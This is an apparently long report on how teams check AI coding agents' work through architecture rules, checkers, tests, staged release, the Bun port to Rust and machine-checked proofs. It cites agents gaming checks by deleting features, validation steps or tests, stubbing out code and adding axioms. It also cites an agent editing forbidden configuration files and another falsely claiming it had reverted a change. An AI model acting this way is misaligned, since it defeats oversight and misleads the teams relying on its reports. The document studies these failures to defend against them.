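In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) tested instructions about architecture by having six AI models each build a small task-management program from a description of its architecture. The program had seven components, and its services were allowed to communicate only through a shared message system. The description came in five formats with the same content, ranging from ordinary prose to TypeScript interfaces, which are code listing the functions each component must provide. Each model worked from each format three times, for 90 trials. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10, and a program checked part of the architecture automatically.

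For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, the average scores for the five formats differed by only 0.17 points. For the four weaker models, the gap between the best and worst formats ranged from 0.83 to 2.42 points. The clearest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implemented 33% of the required web addresses when given the prose description and all of them when given the TypeScript interfaces.

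The results only partly fit Canedo's conclusion that structured descriptions help weaker models most. GPT-5, which Canedo counts among the strong models, had a slightly larger gap than its smaller version, GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap because it scored worst with the TypeScript interfaces, well below its score with prose. The study used one program, ran three trials for each combination and didn't test for statistical significance, so differences of a point or so could be chance. Even with the same format, two of Sonnet's trials scored 7.25 and 9.50.

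Canedo also ran three trials in which Sonnet received the functional requirements but no architecture. The average score fell to 5.08, from 8.42 with the prose description. Much of this drop was almost inevitable, because the judge scored the programs against an architecture the model had never seen. The programs still ran successfully and provided every required web address, which shows that an agent can meet the functional requirements without following an architecture it wasn't given.

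The trials also show why a team shouldn't rely on the agent to run the checks. Sonnet ran its finished program in every trial, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Automatic checks in the harness run no matter which model wrote the code.

### What happens when a checker reports back?

The mechanism in the dependency example has stronger experimental support. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests across ten open-source projects. Many of the defects broke project rules that aren't evident from the code, such as which part may import from which. Three Claude models of different sizes each worked on every pull request five times under each condition. In one condition, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair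 but not the fix.

Wynter counted a repair as successful only if the code also compiled (a computer could translate it into a runnable program) and the feature was still there. The table also shows how often the agent removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it.

| Model | Alone | With findings | With findings, but no check for deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% repaired; 13 removals | 69% repaired; 7 removals | 54% repaired; 19 removals |
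| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% repaired; 31 removals | 90% repaired; 2 removals | 70% repaired; 29 removals |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% repaired; 44 removals | 93% repaired; 0 removals | 85% repaired; 17 removals |

*Each cell covers 125 runs.*

The findings made little difference for defects visible in the code, which the models repaired almost every time without help. For architecture rules, the models alone succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, compared with 35 to 45 with findings (before the check that the code compiled). This suggests that the agents had more trouble discovering a project's rules than following them. The medium model with findings repaired the code in twice as many runs as the large model alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

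A rule that forbids something may need a second rule that protects the purpose of the change. For example, an agent can easily remove a forbidden import by deleting the new file that contains it, and a checker that looks only for violations will accept the deletion. CodeAssure therefore also reports deleted files. But some agents met a layering rule in Python projects by deleting a validation step from a file they kept, which the deletion check didn't cover.

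Wynter's company sells CodeAssure and had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. The experiment therefore estimates the benefit when a team has already written the right rule. Nine free tools with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects because most of the rules were specific to the projects. The two conditions also differed in their instructions, and agents that received the checker's findings could make a second attempt. Even so, the repair rate rose by at least 43 percentage points for all three models, and the comparison without the deletion check changed only that control.

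The experiment didn't include agents that received all the rules in writing but no findings, so it can't separate the value of knowing a rule from the value of a check. *CodeSpec* (2026) comes closer to making that comparison. Its method turns a feature request into executable checks of architecture and behaviour, which give the agent feedback while it works. Canedo reports that this approach passed 71.8% of complex tasks, compared with 43.8% for written specifications. But Canedo also cites *Constraint Decay*, in which Dente and colleagues found that adding architectural constraints to a fixed specification lowered performance by 30 percentage points on average. Each rule gives the agent another way to fail, so a team should add a rule only if breaking it would matter.

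Changes to a harness can make it worse. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found releases of coding-agent software that passed their functional tests but made the agent less effective or less efficient. One project, Qwen Code CLI, had over 300 tests, but none measured how well the agent completed representative coding tasks. A team can catch such declines by running the agent on the same set of tasks before and after each change to its harness. To find out which parts of a harness help, *AI Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping the model and task fixed while adding tools, project memory and verification one level at a time.

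### What the controls miss

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler compares these controls with mistakes she has seen agents make. Computational sensors reliably catch structural faults, such as duplicate code, missing test coverage and forbidden dependencies. AI reviewers can catch some faults that depend on meaning, such as two functions that do the same job with different code. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. In each case, the code may be well structured and do exactly what the agent intended.

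Unnecessary code is hard to remove automatically. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested a program that removed parts of an agent's change as long as the project's tests and the agent's own tests still passed. The program removed about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that no test exercised, and passing tests can't show whether untested behaviour is wanted.

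Even structural checks can miss the kinds of problems they are designed to catch. In 11 of Canedo's 90 trials, the automatic check found no violations but the AI judge gave a score of 5 or less for compliance with the rules. In some cases, components reached each other by routes that an analysis of imports doesn't detect. The judge also made mistakes, and once gave full marks to a program with a forbidden import.

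An incomplete report from a checker can also make an agent's work worse. In one of Wynter's pull requests, a change had broken four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. The small model repaired all four in every run without the checker. When given the checker's finding, it repaired only the reported call in four runs out of five, apparently treating the finding as a complete list. CodeAssure now reports all four, but any gap in a checker could have the same effect.

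Sensors can also conflict. Limits on the length of files and functions led Böckeler's agent to split the dashboard's interface into ever smaller components. This moved the complexity into the long lists of values that the components had to pass to one another, which neither limit measured. After she had built most of the program with automatic checks and little written guidance, an AI review of its overall structure found serious problems, including nearly identical code in three places and settings repeated at every level of the program. She had already noticed that one change to the date selector affected over 40 files.

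These controls are hardest to add to old codebases, which need them most. A strongly typed language automatically checks that a program respects what kind of value each variable holds, and clear boundaries between modules let a team write dependency rules. An old program may have neither, and a new rule may flag thousands of existing violations. A team could record those violations and reject only new ones, which would stop the structure from getting worse but leave the agent working in messy code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same programs and found that agents processed less text when working on the cleaner ones. OpenAI's team had the easiest conditions for building a harness because it started with an empty codebase.

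### Limiting the harm from the errors that remain

Some wrong outputs will get past all of these controls, so the environment should also limit what a wrong output can do. An instruction doesn't impose such a limit. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify any existing code. It changed core configuration files anyway, and the system could no longer start. The agent could not have made this mistake without permission to write to those files.

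Permissions should cover the harness as well as the product, since an agent that can edit a rule can pass a check by weakening that rule. Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only. In an earlier Wynter study, agents needed a person's approval to delete a file. Unattended agents couldn't get that approval, so they had to repair the code instead. Permissions can also stop agents from reaching outside the working environment. Khatri blocked the agents' outgoing network connections, removed their passwords and access keys, and disabled the command that sends code to a shared codebase.

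An agent that tests its work apart from live data can reproduce a bug or crash the program without affecting users. At OpenAI, Codex starts a separate copy of the application for each change, with its own logs and performance measurements, and the copy is discarded afterwards. The copy needs realistic data to reveal the errors users would encounter, but if a team fills it with real customer records, a leak from the copy does as much harm as a leak from the live system.

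Staged release limits how many people an error can reach. Suppose a product has a million users and the team first gives a new version to 1% of them. A defect that affects one user in 1,000 will hit about ten people, instead of 1,000 in a full release, and the team can roll back if it notices. But a defect that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of affecting nobody in the first group. The team would then release the version to everyone, and about ten people would be affected. Staging therefore protects much less against rare failures than against common, visible ones.

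A rollback restores the program but may not restore its data. If the new version overwrote customer addresses, the old version will read the replacements until someone recovers the originals from a backup. A team also can't rely on an agent's claim that it has undone a change. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* includes a case in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it hadn't. An automated check should compare the restored state with a saved copy.

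### Are corrections cheap?

OpenAI's team lets most pull requests merge with few mandatory checks. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

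The condition for reading an output, *p·r·H* > *c*, also applies to making a change wait for a check. Here *c* includes the cost of the delay, which rises when many other changes depend on the one that is waiting. An agent that writes repairs quickly lowers *H*, the harm from an escaped defect. But the repair is only one part of that harm:

*H* = *F* + *t·h* + *U*,

where *F* is the cost of making the repair, *t* the time until it takes effect, *h* the harm done per unit of time and *U* the harm that no repair can undo. Agents mainly reduce *F*. Suppose a change introduces a wrong tax rate and nobody notices for 30 days. An agent may correct the rate in ten minutes, but the company has already sent out a month of wrong invoices. For a data leak, *U* is large however quickly the agent closes it.

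OpenAI's conditions were favourable because most of the users were colleagues, who could report a fault and usually wouldn't suffer much from it. Even so, the team spent a fifth of its week on corrections before it automated the clean-up, and Lopopolo notes that bad patterns spread if nobody removes them promptly. The claim is plausible for faults that are visible, contained and reversible, but the post gives no figures for the total effort spent on corrections or the number of errors that reached users.

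In the SE Radio interview, Böckeler explains that she sets the level of supervision by three factors: how likely the agent is to make a mistake, how much damage the mistake would do, and how easily someone would detect it. A change to a chart's colours can merge immediately, but one that deletes records, moves money or sends messages to customers should wait, even if the agent rarely gets such changes wrong. Imprint's approval rule for configuration changes follows the same logic.

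A team can also redesign an action to make it reversible. If the program hides deleted records for a month before erasing them, someone has a month to notice a mistaken deletion and restore the records.

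## What can tests and other automatic checks establish?

An automatic check has to observe what an output does, for instance by running a program, and compare that with what it should do. Observing is easier, because an agent can produce thousands of test inputs. It is harder to get the right answer to compare against, the source of which is called the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) that researchers had worked on generating test inputs for nearly four decades but had given the oracle much less attention.

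They compare real oracles with an imaginary perfect one, *G*, which always gives the right verdict. A real oracle *D* is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. For any behaviour *a*:

- sound: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)
- complete: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

An oracle, the check that decides whether an output is correct, is unsound if it lets a defect through and incomplete if it raises a false alarm. In general no oracle can be both sound and complete, and many cover only some inputs or some aspects of the result. How much a pass establishes depends largely on where the right answer came from, which may be worked examples, general properties, an existing implementation, relations between runs, or other records.

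### Worked examples

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a bill's total in cents and the number of people splitting it, and returns each person's share.

An example test runs the function on one input and compares the result with an answer somebody has worked out separately. For 900 cents and three people, that answer is 300 cents each.

Suppose the agent's first version divides the total by the number of people and rounds down. It passes this test, but for 1,000 cents it returns three shares of 333, which leaves out one cent. A second test that expects 334, 333 and 333 would catch the error, but the tester has to think of trying a total that doesn't divide evenly.

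An agent that failed to handle leftover cents in the function may also leave them out of its test examples. If it gets the expected answers by running its own function, the tests will pass even if the function is wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues which found that language models write less accurate tests when the prompt contains incorrect code.

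### General properties

Property-based testing replaces individual answers with rules that every answer must satisfy. It works as follows:

1. Someone states the rules. For the bill, the shares must add up to the total, and the largest and smallest share may differ by at most one cent.
2. A program generates random inputs within set limits, such as totals up to 100,000 cents and groups of up to 20 people.
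3. It runs the function on each input and checks the rules.
4. When a rule fails, the program looks for a simpler input that also fails, so that the fault is easier to understand.

Nobody has to calculate any shares by hand. The version that rounds down breaks the first rule whenever the total doesn't divide evenly. With three people, a random total divides evenly one time in three, so the chance that 20 random totals all divide evenly and miss the fault is (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. The testing program might first find a failure with 48,317 cents and seven people, then reduce it to one cent and two people, where both shares round down to zero.

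Random inputs are much worse at finding rare faults. If a share *f* of inputs triggers a fault, *N* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*N*. After 10,000 tests pass, a team can be 95% confident that the function breaks the rules on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs. This holds only for inputs like those the program generated. For example, real bills may include refunds, and the program may never have generated a negative total.

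The second rule is there because an agent might account for the missing cent by making the last person pay whatever is left. If ten people split 1,009 cents this way, nine would pay 100 and the last would pay 109. The table compares three versions of the function.

| Version | Example: 900 cents, three people | Shares add up to the total | Shares differ by at most one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays an equal share, rounded down | Pass | Fail | Pass |
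| As above, but the last person also pays what is left | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| As the first, but the leftover cents go to different people, one each | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Together the two rules determine everything about the split except who pays the extra cents. If *n* people split the bill, the smallest share is *m*, and *k* people pay one cent more, then the total is *nm* + *k*, with *k* smaller than *n*. So *m* must be the total divided by *n*, rounded down, and *k* must be the remainder.

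The third version can still be wrong. Suppose three flatmates are splitting an electricity bill of 1,000 cents. They used 50, 30 and 20 units and expected to pay in proportion, so their shares should be 500, 300 and 200, but the function returns 334, 333 and 333. It passes both rules on every input, while the function they wanted would fail the second rule.

More random inputs can't reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the rules. A person could spot it from one worked example with names in it, or by noticing that the function never receives anybody's electricity use. This is a good reason to keep a few examples for the user to read, even when most of the tests check properties.

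Some properties apply to almost any program, the simplest being that it shouldn't crash. Barr and colleagues call such a property an implicit oracle. Fuzzing relies on it by feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checking for crashes. This might reveal that the bill function divides by zero when the group is empty, but it would never detect a missing cent.

A programmer can also write a property into the function itself as an assertion, a condition the program checks each time the function runs. The program would then check that the shares add up to the total for every real bill, including kinds that no test covered.

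### An existing implementation

Differential testing uses a second program as the oracle. You give both programs the same inputs, compare their results and investigate each difference. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed it for programs written to find answers that nobody knew in advance.

Suppose the flatmates have used a spreadsheet for years to divide their bills by use, and they ask an agent to write a function to replace it. They can run both on 1,000 old or invented bills. If the results differ, the new function may be wrong, the spreadsheet may be wrong, or the request may not have specified the correct result. For example, if one gives a leftover cent to the first person and the other gives it to the last, neither is wrong. Someone has to decide which differences matter before a program can do the comparison.

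Agreement is convincing only to the extent that the two programs are independent. If each is wrong on 1% of inputs and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 input in 10,000, and even then they'd probably give different wrong answers. But two AI models that receive the same vague request might both divide the bill equally, and would then agree on every input. A team that uses this method on AI-written code should vary more than just the model, for example by having a person write the second specification.

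Regression testing applies the same idea to successive versions of one program. The previous version is the oracle for everything that was supposed to stay the same. This works well for bug fixes and changes that tidy up code. A new feature needs new expected results because the old version can't supply them. When the requirements change, some of the old answers become wrong. If the flatmates switch from equal shares to shares by use, the old tests will fail on most bills, and an agent told to make every test pass might undo the change.

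### Relations between runs

When there is no known answer or second program to compare with, metamorphic testing can check how the result changes when the input changes in a known way. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes *e*ˣ. A tester who doesn't know *e*^0.3 can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the two results multiply to 1, apart from rounding.

Doubling everyone's recorded use should leave their shares of the electricity bill unchanged. Suppose the function wrongly rounds each person's use down to a whole unit. Two people who used 1.5 and 1 units would each pay 500 cents of a 1,000-cent bill. With the figures doubled to 3 and 2, they would pay 600 and 400. Because the shares have changed, the tester knows there is a fault without working out the correct split.

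The method misses errors that affect both runs alike. A function that ignores use altogether also returns the same shares when use doubles.

The relations also need to be chosen carefully, because a correct function can violate one that seems obvious, such as that a larger bill should never lower anyone's share. Suppose the function rounds each exact share down and gives the leftover cents to the people whose shares had the largest fractions of a cent, which is a reasonable method. For people who used 6, 6 and 2 units, a bill of 10 cents splits into 4, 4 and 2. A bill of 11 cents splits into 5, 5 and 1, so the third person pays less even though the bill is larger. Mathematicians call this effect the Alabama paradox when it occurs in the allocation of seats in parliaments. A test based on this relation would report a fault even though the function does exactly what its author intended. The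 flatmates might decide that they dislike the method, but that is a choice about what they want.

Metamorphic tests also work where the output isn't a number. Zhou and colleagues, as Barr and colleagues describe, tested search engines by checking that a search for pages matching either of two terms returned at least as many results as a search for one of them. To test an AI system that reads invoices, a team could change the supplier's logo and check that the extracted payment date stays the same. Because the system's output may vary between runs even on the same invoice, the team would need to run each version of the invoice several times and compare how often the date changes.

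### Agreement with other records

Reports and database records don't run, so automatic checks compare them with format rules, with themselves and with other documents.

A format rule limits what a field may contain. It can require a valid date, but 03/04/2026 is valid whether the supplier meant 3 April or 4 March. An international bank account number (IBAN) has stronger protection because it contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. Misreading any single digit makes the check fail, and a random wrong number passes only about once in 97 times. But if an agent copies the customer's account number from the invoice instead of the supplier's, the check still passes because both are valid IBANs.

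Reconciliation checks whether figures that should agree do. On an invoice, the lines and the tax should add up to the total. If the agent reads a line of 45.50 as 46.50 or skips a line, the figures won't add up, and a program can send the invoice to a person. Two errors that cancel out will pass, and so will a wrong supplier name, because it isn't part of the sum. A correctly copied invoice can also fail the check if the supplier added it up wrong.

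Checking an invoice's total against its line items is useful only if the two come from separate places. If the agent calculates the total from the lines it extracted instead of copying the printed total, the sum will always match. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note is a stronger check because other people made those records. It can reveal an invoice for goods that never arrived, which checking the invoice's arithmetic would not.

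A program can check a quotation by searching the source for its exact words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This catches invented and altered quotations with little effort, but it doesn't show whether a quotation is fair. The quotation "the drug is safe for children" would match a source containing the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug is safe for children". The unsupported citations that Lotz and Wenzel described pose the same problem. A program can reduce the reading by placing each quotation beside the paragraph it came from, so that a person reads one paragraph instead of the whole source.

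### Checks that stop checking

A pass doesn't show that the output is right if the check didn't run or measured something other than the intended result. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice's software platform that agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She could try out a page to see whether it worked, but she depended on automatic checks for less visible things, such as whether a backup was usable. Several of these checks themselves failed, and no one noticed at first.

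Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. Restoring the backup and comparing it with the original would have tested the intended result. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report's pass rate included only the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks stop running and the other 80 pass, such a report shows 100%. Dividing by the number of checks that should have run gives 80%.

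False alarms can also do harm when a check triggers automatic action. In the most serious incident, a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

The researchers also looked for missing checks by comparing the operator's collection with four outside lists of security risks and requirements that she hadn't used to build it. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items they compared. The other 15 are possible gaps for a team to consider, but the coverage doesn't show that the platform was secure, since a check can address a risk and still fail to detect it. The study covers one operator and one platform, so it can't show how common such failures are.

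### What compilers show

Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their programs into machine instructions that few of them read. Ferris and Bonilla use this as a precedent. When the early language FORTRAN replaced much hand-written machine code in the 1950s, checking each instruction became less practical, and people turned to other ways of gaining confidence in the translation.

A conformance suite is a large, shared set of test programs for compilers, with expected results that follow from the definition of the programming language. The US National Bureau of Standards had one for FORTRAN by 1973. Such a suite has the advantage that the makers of a particular compiler didn't choose the expected results, but it still contains only the cases that somebody thought of.

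Random differential testing goes beyond those cases. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each constructed to have only one correct result. The tester compiles a program with several compilers and runs every compiled version. If one version prints a different result from the others, the tester suspects a bug in the compiler that produced it.

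Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. These included compilers that had already been tested and widely used for years. People could rely on them anyway, presumably because most ordinary programs don't trigger the remaining bugs. Some compilers are now also supported by mathematical proofs.

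Compilers are a precedent for trusting unread output, but coding agents lack several of the conditions that made this work. The definition of a programming language largely settles what a translation must do, while an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means. Ferris and Bonilla add that agents act in environments that change as they work, and may modify their own tests. A compiler also does the same job for all its users, so a fix for one benefits everyone, and its output can be compared with that of competing compilers. When an agent writes a new feature, nobody has used the resulting program before, and there is no competing version to compare it with.

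An agent works most like a compiler when it translates an existing program into another language, because the old program largely determines what the new one should do.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate all of Bun into the programming language Rust in May 2026. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or from never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many errors of the first kind, and Rust releases most memory automatically.

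The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines without comments, and the change that replaced it added just over a million lines. The port took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude model that did the translation, so he has an interest in the result.

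The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun can run, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. AI reviewers used the original Zig code as a second oracle and compared the translated files with it. The Rust compiler was a third check, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

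In the first full automated test run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Even a failed test needed interpretation. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file without an error. The test failed because it required the new version to have the old version's limit.

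#### What Sumner examined himself

Sumner couldn't read a million lines closely in 11 days, so he concentrated on the process. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and read through the resulting guide. He tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

While the agents worked, he read samples of their output and changed their instructions when he found a recurring fault. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

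Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried several commands by hand. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and read a lot of the Rust code next to the original.

#### Defects the tests missed

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Three of them show different ways to get past a large test suite:

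- An assertion in the Zig code also carried out a necessary step, adding a file to the list used for live updates. The translation used a kind of assertion that Rust removes from release versions, so the step disappeared with it. Live updates then failed in some projects. The debug version, which developers use to find faults, still worked.
- An agent had left a placeholder value in the code that manages file names. This lowered the number of names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
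- A command that lists package updates printed the name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because the new code mistook part of a hyperlink for a colour instruction.

The count of 19 came early, when the only people running the new code were those who had chosen a preview version and users of products built on it. Bun (2026) released the Rust version to everyone as version 1.4 on 20 August. The notes for the next update, 1.4.1, list further faults that first appeared in 1.4.0. For example, some web requests with short time limits stopped too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. Version 1.4 also contained many new features, and the notes don't separate faults in those features from faults in the translation.

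After the merge, new kinds of checks found more defects in code that had already passed every test. The team began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read code and data files, and about 100 billion runs led to around 15 pull requests with fixes.

#### Was the test suite enough?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the argument for the port contradicts itself. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, given what Sumner and the AI reviewers read, but the objection is otherwise fair. Passing the suite can't prove that the new version has no bugs, and the 19 faults show that it had some.

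The decision to merge, though, required only the weaker claim that the new version would be no worse than the old. Many of the bugs that the suite had missed involved memory, and Rust provides a separate defence against those. That defence is incomplete because about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly.

Kelley's point applies more strongly to translation mistakes. Developers usually write tests for the features they build and the bugs they find. Nobody had a reason to test whether an assertion would disappear from the release version, because in Zig it couldn't. A test suite developed for one program may therefore miss a larger share of the faults introduced by translating it.

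The evidence so far suggests that the port improved Bun overall. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in 1.4.0. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of these gains came from work done after the translation, and comparing 128 with 19 favors the port because users had less time to find its faults. The software company Prisma ran the port in production and found that it behaved better than the stable release under the conditions that mattered to its service, but said people still needed to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

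Few tasks provide this much to check an agent's work against. Gergely's newsletter article on the port, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says the conditions for repeating it include an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The rest of version 1.4 shows that the available checks vary by task. Bun aims to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, an older JavaScript system, so the team can use Node's own tests as a conformance suite, and version 1.4 added 1,517 of them. The same release introduced a built-in tool for controlling a web browser. Node.js has no equivalent, so the team had to decide for itself what the right behaviour was.

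## When can a proof replace inspection?

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input at once. Take the function that splits a bill of *T* cents among *n* people. It gives each person the rounded-down share *q* and spreads the *r* leftover cents over different people, one each, so *T* = *nq* + *r*. It charges *q* + 1 cents to *r* people and *q* cents to the other *n* − *r*, and therefore collects

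*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = *T*.

This line of algebra proves that no cent goes missing for any bill or group size, whereas ten thousand random tests would only have shown that the fault is rare.

People make mistakes in proofs, and AI models can write convincing ones with gaps. For a machine-checked proof, the author writes the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks them (Lean and Rocq are widely used). A small part of that program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the reader doesn't have to trust its author, whether that is a mathematician or an unreliable AI model.

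This also makes repeated attempts safe. If an ordinary check lets through 10% of defective outputs, an agent that submits seven different defective versions has about an even chance of getting at least one past it. A proof checker rejects every false proof, however many are submitted, so a team can let a model fail a hundred times and keep the attempt that passes.

In Dafny and Verus, two other verification tools, the author writes conditions and hints into the program, and a solver tries to confirm the conditions automatically. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that nobody can re-check a Verus verdict outside Verus, unlike a Lean proof, which anyone can re-check from its file. Dafny and Verus users have to trust a larger program than a kernel.

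### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still trusts the kernel, the axioms and the specification. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is a small program that many people use, so it is easier to get right than the millions of lines it may check.

Axioms are statements that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. An agent could add another that declares its function correct, and the proof would then take one line. In a test on 100 software tasks, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 5 model solved all 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 without disallowed axioms. The other 11 proofs may still be correct, but accepting them requires trusting more than the kernel.

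An agent can also change the claim and prove something easier. *RAIN* (2026), which describes an agent that writes Rocq proofs, therefore runs the proof checker, confirms that the theorem is unchanged, and looks for new axioms and for commands that skip a proof, instead of relying on the agent's report of success. Serbanuta and colleagues apply similar rules in Lean and then re-check each proof in a clean copy of the project.

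The tool Rust-Prover translates programs from Rust into Lean, so people must also trust the translation. The translated programs produced the same results as the originals on all 19,555 test cases from 105 problems.

### Proving the producer or proving each output

Researchers have used proofs in two ways to gain confidence in compilers. One way is to prove the compiler itself correct. John McCarthy and James Painter did this in 1967 for a very simple compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions. Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language with a machine-checked proof. Its central theorem has roughly this form:

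for every source program *S*, if the compiler turns *S* into *C*, then *C* behaves as *S* prescribes.

One proof that a compiler is correct covers every later translation, as long as nobody changes the compiler. The proof covers only the parts it describes. CompCert has such a proof, and the wrong-code bugs that Csmith's random tests found in it came from outside those parts.

The alternative is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and two colleagues introduced in 1998. It does not require proving the compiler correct. After each run, a separate program tries to prove that this particular *C* behaves as *S* prescribes. This check must be repeated each time, but the compiler can be large, change every week and contain bugs. Ferris and Bonilla cite both methods as precedents for AI-written code.

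A language model's outputs can only be proved correct one at a time. A proof of the model itself would have to show that every program it writes does what the user asked for, which is false because models sometimes write wrong programs. Nobody could state that claim exactly either, because a request in ordinary English, unlike a compiler's input, has no precise meaning to compare the program with.

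Proving each output correct requires no assumption about the model, so a team can switch to a new model and trust accepted proofs as much as before. The drawback is that the check rejects a correct program if the agent can't find a proof.

### A specification for sorting

The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Here is a complete program in Dafny that claims to sort a list of whole numbers:

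```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The line that starts with "ensures" is a postcondition, a statement that must hold whenever the program finishes. It requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the program satisfies the specification for every input.

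The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, which rules out a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. With both conditions, each input has exactly one correct output. If the list held invoices sorted by due date, two invoices with the same date could appear in either order, and a user who cares which comes first would need another condition.

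Real systems can have even weaker specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny confirmed basic properties, such as that the program finishes, and assumed the worked examples were true instead of proving them. Most of the programs were fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but verification added little to what those tests had shown.

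A team can apply fault seeding to a specification instead of a program by checking that the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [], [1, 3] and [3, 1, 3]. A specification that only requires the output to be in order will wrongly accept [] and [1, 3], which shows that it must also require the output to keep every element of the input.

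### How well AI systems write verified code

Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the success rate in Lean was 27% when researchers released a large benchmark for verified code in 2025. In May 2026, another benchmark, VeriContest, gave models Rust programs with specifications and tested whether they could write the Verus proofs. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems.

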